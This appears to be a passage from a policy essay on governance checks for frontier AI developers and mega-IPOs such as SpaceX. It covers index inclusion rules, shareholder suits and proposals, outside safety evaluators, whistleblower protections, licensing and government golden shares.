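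S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) refused to exempt very large companies, such as SpaceX, from the remaining rules. They must still show a year of profits, trade for 12 months and have at least 10% of their shares available to the public. In *SpaceX and other mega IPOs may wait years*, Lipschultz and Hajric (2026) report that SpaceX might not qualify until 2028, and that quick entry would have forced index funds to buy about $14 billion of its shares. But none of these rules concerns voting rights, so SpaceX can eventually join without Musk giving up any control.

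Other providers made entry easier. Nasdaq cut its waiting period from three months to 15 trading days, and SpaceX joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to ABC News' *SpaceX joins the Nasdaq 100, clearing way for potential investment influx* (2026). FTSE Russell's *Russell US Equity Indexes* (2026) sets a wait of five trading days for the largest new listings. FTSE Russell kept its 5% voting rule but gave companies 12 months to meet it if they fell short because of restrictions on early investors' sales.

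Officials responsible for public pension money in New York, Illinois and Maryland called this a "race to the bottom". In the New York City Comptroller's *Letter to the London Stock Exchange Group and FTSE Russell* (2026), they asked whether FTSE Russell would remove a company that still failed the test after a year. SpaceX may well pass, since shareholders other than Musk have almost 18% of the votes. But the test does little to limit control, because a founder with 95% of the votes can satisfy it.

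### Access to courts and shareholder votes

Federal and state lawmakers could remove some of the barriers SpaceX has set up against investor lawsuits. Congress could follow Delaware and ban compulsory arbitration of investors' claims, or the SEC could go back to discouraging it. Texas could also let shareholders who fall short of the 3% threshold for derivative suits qualify with a stake worth a set dollar amount, like the $2 million in Delaware's rule for public benefit corporations.

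The Alliance to Protect Shareholder Value is campaigning against forced arbitration. Governance Intelligence's *Shareholder advocacy group challenges SpaceX governance ahead of blockbuster $1.75 trn IPO* (2026) lists the coalition's members, which include consumer groups and the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers. Defenders of high shareholding thresholds for lawsuits argue that lawyers bring weak cases in the hope of a settlement. A low dollar threshold would keep out people with only a few shares while letting pension funds sue.

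Making lawsuits easier to bring would mainly help investors whom a company had cheated. It would also help in suits against directors who ignored safety warnings, but courts would still defer to an informed board that lawfully approved a risky model.

Shareholder proposals have also become harder to bring. SEC staff used to review companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot, but largely stopped for the 2026 season. Proposals fell from 951 in 2025 to about 789 in 2026, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). The change mattered most at Amazon, where none of the seven proposals it tried to exclude in 2026 went to a vote, compared with four of 12 the year before. The SEC could restore the reviews without new legislation. Most proposals would still be advisory, but they give investors a public way to raise a concern before anyone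 has grounds to sue.

### Checks that don't depend on shareholders

State attorneys general already have legal power to make charities serve their stated purpose, and California and Delaware used that power in OpenAI's restructuring. But it doesn't extend to Anthropic, Meta, Google or SpaceX, which were never charities. The main objection is political, because voters elect the attorney general in both states, and an ambitious one could use a dispute over a charity to demand changes unrelated to its mission, such as how a chatbot answers questions about an election.

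Outside evaluators such as METR can tell a board things that the company's managers have missed or prefer not to report, but in the United States developers are mostly free to deny them access to internal models. California's 2025 law on frontier developers requires them to disclose how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any. Evaluators who depend on a company's permission may also hesitate to offend it. As a partial remedy, a developer's board could hire the safety evaluator itself and receive the findings directly. Federal law has required a similar arrangement for financial audits since 2002, when it made the board's audit committee, rather than management, responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor. Developers might object that this would give more outsiders access to valuable secrets, and a captive board could still ignore the findings.

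California's law also bars companies from punishing staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they reasonably warn managers or officials of a catastrophic danger. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with directors every quarter. This gives the board information that doesn't pass through the chief executive, though three months can be a long time in AI research. The ban on punishment leaves out many engineers whose jobs don't formally involve safety. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would cover more employees, as well as contractors. Companies worry that reports could expose trade secrets or security flaws, but they can reduce this risk by setting up secure channels to officials. All such protections will be less useful if AI takes over most of the work, because fewer people will be in a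 position to report anything.

Licensing would go further, because a developer would need a regulator's permission before it trained or released certain models. Regulators already require similar permission for nuclear plants and new drugs. Altman himself suggested a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed one that year, but licensing remains a proposal in the United States. Critics fear that the largest developers would help write rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to meet. A president could also pressure the agency to favour friendly companies. A licence that covered only public releases would miss dangerous systems that a company used internally.

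A golden share is a special share that lets a government veto particular company decisions without owning much of the company. Britain kept such shares in several companies it privatised. In 2025, the US government obtained one in U.S. Steel as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. It gives the president a veto over closing certain plants or moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. A Chinese state fund owns 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and can appoint one of the subsidiary's directors. Golden shares in American AI developers are still only an idea, but they could let officials block a release or a change of control even if the founder held every vote.

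But a golden share would also give the government a direct hold over a powerful technology. The U.S. Steel share gives Donald Trump or his nominee a veto while he is president. A president with similar rights at a frontier developer could block safeguards as well as dangerous models, or trade consent for help with surveillance. Davidson and his co-authors warn that a head of government might use AI to seize power, and a golden share could make that easier. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by limiting the share to a few specific vetoes and requiring a court to approve each use. These limits would make the veto harder to abuse, but waiting for a court might also make officials too slow to stop a model before its release.
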